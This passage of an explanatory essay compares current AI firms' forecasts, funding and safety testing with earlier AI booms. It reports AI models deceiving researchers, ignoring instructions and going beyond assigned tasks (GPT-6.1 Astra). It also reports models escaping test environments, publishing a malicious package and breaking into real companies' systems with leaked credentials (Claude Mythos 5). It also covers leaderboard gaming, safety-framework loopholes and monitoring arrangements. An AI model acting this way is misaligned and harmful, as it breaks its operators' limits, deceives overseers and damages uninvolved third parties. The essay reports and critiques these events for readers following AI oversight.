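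Five well-known forecasts cannot show how often such forecasts come true, because people remember bold predictions better than dull ones. But the five include errors in both directions. For example, Anthropic's most optimistic target for 2026 was less than half of what it had reached by July, even though the company had a strong incentive to show investors a high number.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

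DARPA's leaders described Strategic Computing differently to different audiences. Google DeepMind's statements about its progress in the autumn of 2026 raise the question of whether it did something similar.

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress from using AI. According to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab's internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

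The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and also credited it with faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Both statements could be true. Suppose the capability index usually rises by 10 points a year, but each new point is harder to gain than the last. Without AI's help, the same researchers might now manage only 6 points. If AI contributes the other 4, the index still rises by 10. A report on the trend would then show no speed-up, even though a manager could correctly say that AI supplied 40 per cent of the gains.

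The two statements also covered slightly different things. The October report used figures up to September, before most of the Gemini 4 models came out. And a lab can release models more often without making each one a bigger advance, for example if AI agents shorten debugging.

Two explanations of the lab's progress are harder to reconcile. In October the lab attributed Argon's unusually good score to computing power and organisation, but in November Kavukcuoglu credited AI with much of the recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* points out that Google has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from automated research. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell which explanation deserves more weight.

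Each account suited its audience. People who read safety reports worry about AI that speeds up its own development, so a steady trend reassures them. Investors who read the *Financial Times* want to know what Alphabet is getting for up to $205 billion of spending this year. But nothing suggests that Kavukcuoglu didn't believe what he said. Ten days earlier, he had said on the company's podcast that AI agents already controlled some of the computing power used to develop the next models, but that the lab was still far from a system that could produce successive generations of models without people.

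OpenAI's move into advertising is a clearer case of a company disappointing one audience to satisfy another. Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" and ads a "last resort". In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, a decision in which users who had relied on his remarks had no say. By August its advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the annualised revenue OpenAI reported for September. Landymore calls the introduction of ads the betrayal of a core promise. Altman could answer that a company may eventually use a last resort, and that OpenAI's losses are large enough to justify doing so.

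### How the funding differs from the earlier projects

Shareholders can react much faster than Congress, which never asked what had become of the machine intelligence it paid for in 1983. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to worry about AI spending, although a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

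However, selling shares does not necessarily change what a company does. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of the votes at Alphabet. An investor who thinks the companies' plans are too optimistic can sell but cannot stop them, just as nobody could remove Lenat from Cycorp.

Today's AI companies also differ from ICOT in having paying customers. Almost nobody outside ICOT's project used its machines, whereas businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. These businesses can judge a coding assistant by whether it helps their programmers, regardless of what Altman or Amodei predicts for next year. Such customers also protected Cycorp, but they protect OpenAI less because their payments do not yet cover its costs and investors have to make up the difference. Forecasts matter more to those investors because what they get back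 depends on the company's future.

Competition makes some claims easier to check. A business can give the same task to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compare the results in an afternoon, which nobody could do with Cyc. Competition also influences the figures that companies give investors. OpenAI gave its $70 billion figure because investors wanted to compare the company with a rival that counted sales more generously. Competition also affects prices, and OpenAI's recent growth came partly from what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts".

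The biggest difference is that the technology has often improved sooner than experts expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected it to solve about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it solved about 50 per cent. Lighthill had advised comparing new predictions with the record of old ones. That record was poor in 1973, but today it includes errors by sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

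### Researchers on the comparison with past booms

Many researchers thought in 2025 that expectations had again exceeded the evidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, surveyed 475 people for a report that March. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 79 per cent said public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. Such doubts deserve attention, because the vision researchers who objected to Kelly's dates for the robot vehicle were right. But the survey is old for a fast-moving field, and it asked about AGI, which a company does not need in order to sell a useful product.

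In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished between what a model can do and how quickly organisations change their work to use it. They expected that change to take decades, as it did with electricity. If they are right, AI could become as capable as forecast, but the revenue needed to pay for data centres could still arrive too late.

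Revenue has so far grown faster than one would expect from this argument. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the start of 2026 and about $50 billion in September. Spending on AI shows that customers are trying it and think it is worth the price, but it is weaker evidence of how deeply they have changed their work or whether they would pay enough to make OpenAI profitable.

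The main argument against the comparison is that researchers can now measure progress on a wide range of tasks, whereas DARPA's planners had no measured trend of progress in computer vision. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and models released later in 2025 kept to the trend or beat it.

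Steady improvement on a test can still mislead people about work that the test leaves out. METR's tasks had clear instructions and results that a computer could usually score, while much office work has neither. Martin Marietta's vehicle also improved from one demonstration to the next on roads its engineers knew. Thousands of companies now use AI models on work that the developers never saw, which weakens the comparison, but it is still a reason to test the models on messier tasks before extending the trend to whole occupations.

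Investors could lose a lot of money even if the technology keeps improving. During the dot-com boom, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell, and several went bankrupt before internet traffic grew enough to use it. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the current spending on AI infrastructure may never pay off. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the harm could spread well beyond Silicon Valley, because technology companies increasingly borrow to build, which could make loans more expensive for everyone else.

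## Safety testing and the reporting of failure at today's AI companies

A company that has signed 30-year leases on data centres loses money whenever a finished model has to wait for safety tests. The builders of DARPA's robot vehicle had a different reason to avoid hard tests in public, which would have shown that their machine barely worked. Today's leading models work well enough to sell, so their makers are tempted to release them, or to train more powerful ones, before anyone has shown that they are safe.

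Some safety tests measure whether a model could help a person do serious harm, such as by designing a biological weapon. Others check whether the model misbehaves, such as by deceiving its users or breaking into computers unrelated to its task. The value of these tests depends on how long the testers have, who chooses the tests, and what the company publishes when a model fails.

### From six months to a few days

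In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but now sometimes had less than a week. One tester called this "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Shorter tests are not always worse, since testers can automate their work and reuse tests from earlier models. But Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had fewer resources and became less thorough as OpenAI raced to keep its lead. All three outlets summarised the same article, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter, so they count as one piece of evidence.

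Even willing outside testers may lack tests hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. METR wanted to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities but could not, and concluded that it would need to write harder tasks. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run a research project of several weeks on its own. METR based this judgement partly on the trend in earlier models, but it also depended on information from Anthropic, the company whose model it was testing.

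External testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and outsiders cannot tell from the model alone whether anyone monitored that use properly. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it tests models for deception and hoped to be invited into the companies, but later events supported the argument.

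### Twenty-seven private entries

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 model with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. It had earned the score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Although this doesn't test safety, the episode is an unusually well-documented case of a company choosing which test results the public sees.

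*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few large companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

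Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, just as picking the shortest of ten estimates exaggerates how soon a project will finish. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

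The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good entries would then, on average, score about two standard errors too high:

2 × 11 = 22 points.

Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of what it gained by choosing among them would have been real.

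Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was treating those models unfairly. Their simulation results are also inconsistent, since ten private versions add about 100 points in one passage and twenty add about 50 in another. The experiment with identical copies is more convincing because it used real votes and its reasoning is easy to follow.

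They also found that companies could train models for the test. When 70 per cent of a model's additional training data came from the Arena, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

A company could weaken a safety test by the same kind of selection. Suppose a test misses an unsafe model one time in ten, and a company tries ten unsafe versions, intending to release the first that passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

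1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

Anyone who saw only the final result would think the chance of error was 10 per cent. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions. The same rule would help readers of a company's safety report, who need to know how many versions failed before one passed.

### Promises with a way out

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These are promises to the public and governments more than to funders, though investors read them too. The companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them.

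OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, the same month as the report about shorter testing. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with these through its rules for users instead. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Around that time, a former employee complained that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

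Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training whenever a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. The third version, adopted in 2026, made any delay depend on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. If the company is ahead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe, it should hold back until it has a strong argument that the risk is under control or until it has lost its lead. If it were two months ahead and needed five months to fix a problem, it would have to wait all five months under the 2023 framework but could resume after two under the 2026 version.

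There is a reasonable case for such conditions. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the public may be no safer. Some promoters of these frameworks also saw them as drafts for future laws, and the frameworks could be useful in that way even if no company kept every promise. But if every company's promise lapses when a rival breaks its own, one careless company can release all the others.

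### Models that stayed on the shelf

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this claim on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

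Unnamed sources cannot show how common these views are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article also describes models that both companies were still holding back. It is therefore good evidence that the companies were under pressure, but not that they had given in to it.

OpenAI had already resisted that pressure once. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

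OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, so shelving it meant giving up a commercial advantage. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before. It could cancel one product because it had others to sell, whereas Martin Marietta had only one vehicle, which had to drive on a set date.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprinted the key passage. In it, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves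 as intended) and protect the model better against theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who favour a pause in AI research, estimated that the six-week delay to the training run would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn in that time.

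The forecasters expected a larger effect from a less noticeable measure, Anthropic's experimental plan to wait 14 days before using a new model to make future models more capable. They estimated that if the company did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effect is larger because the wait applies to each new model.

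These forecasts depend on a model of events that nobody has seen, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also estimate only how long the delay postpones danger. Amodei said the delay was meant to gain time for security and alignment work, and six weeks could be valuable for that even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have. Outsiders could better judge the delay's value if Anthropic published what it had fixed by January.

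### Incidents that testing did not predict

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems.

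The models had been doing a common security exercise in which they had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

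In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that explanation. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

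The first search had also missed some records containing a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in the simulation, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic published the newer models' rate even though it might worry customers.

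The most important admission was that Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

The companies also changed how they worked, though neither stopped developing new models. Anthropic followed up the incidents on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

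This is a better record of reporting failure than any of the four older projects left. DARPA dropped its missed milestones quietly, and Cycorp probably had internal test results that it never published. But Anthropic chose what to search for and how to describe what it found. There were some outside checks. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts.

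### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the same access its employees have, and on 12 September Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies then acted rather differently.

| Evaluator | Arrangement | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require some redactions |
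| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its assessment of how good those tests are |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe METR's position. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the positions of the other two evaluators. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. OpenAI's terms, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, allow it to redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay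 publication.

OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access later, but wrote that OpenAI seemed to be retreating from a pledge it had made only two months earlier. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different and weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had agreed to work with independent evaluators.

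Anthropic kept closer to its word, and in its first results METR was able to disagree publicly with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

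However, its readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a valid safety reason, since faster rivals could make the race more dangerous, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons.

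Before the evaluators published these results, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

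METR's public disagreement partly addresses the criticism that evaluators lack independence, but they still lack legal power. Their funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a severe report on a popular model could be awkward for it. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent work.

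### Which older lessons still apply

The lesson about deadlines applies almost unchanged. Testing usually comes near the end of a project, so when earlier work runs late and the deadline stays fixed, testers have less time. Martin Marietta's engineers had no time for experiments that might fail, and OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days. This problem arises largely regardless of how well the machine works. OpenAI avoided it in September by giving up its fixed date.

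The lesson about prepared tests may matter even more now. The computer professionals who criticised Strategic Computing in 1985 warned that testers can stage only the situations they have thought of. Anthropic's missing security exercise is an example. A capable model can also do more than a weak one in an unexpected situation. DARPA's vehicle drove off the road when its software failed, but Mythos 5 found a way to register an account, publish its malicious program and break into a company.

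Satisfied users, however, provide less protection than they used to. Naval officers could judge whether FRESH's plans were sensible, and Cycorp's customers could check the answers they had paid for. A programmer can judge an AI model's code in the same way, but cannot tell from months of good work how the model would behave in a rare situation. People who don't use the model may also be harmed. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed the malicious program had taken no part in Anthropic's test.

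Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is also a poor way to check a claim that a model is safe. By the mid-1990s anyone could see that Cyc was not yet learning by reading, and the failed forecast had hurt nobody. But if a company wrongly forecasts that its model is safe, people may find out only when the model does damage. Even a long period without accidents may mean only that the dangerous situation has not yet come up.

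The older projects also give little guidance on how to read an admission of failure. A company that admits its model broke into three organisations is also telling investors how capable the model is, whereas DARPA would have impressed nobody in 1985 by announcing that its vehicle could not reliably find the road. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of having beaten OpenAI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. De Garis's warnings about his artificial brain also made it sound more powerful.

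That suspicion is fair for a general warning but less convincing for Anthropic's September account, which admitted that the first explanation was wrong, that a search missed an incident and that the safety tests gave no warning. Such admissions are unlikely to attract investors. Actions that cost money, such as shelving a finished model and losing its sales, are even stronger evidence, since merely calling a model dangerous may increase sales.

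Today's models work, unlike the earlier machines that failed, but the methods for controlling them are not yet reliable. Mills's sources say that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. In that respect, AI safety resembles computer vision in 1983, when DARPA set dates for abilities that nobody knew how to produce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic planned to start training its next model in January, but Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress.
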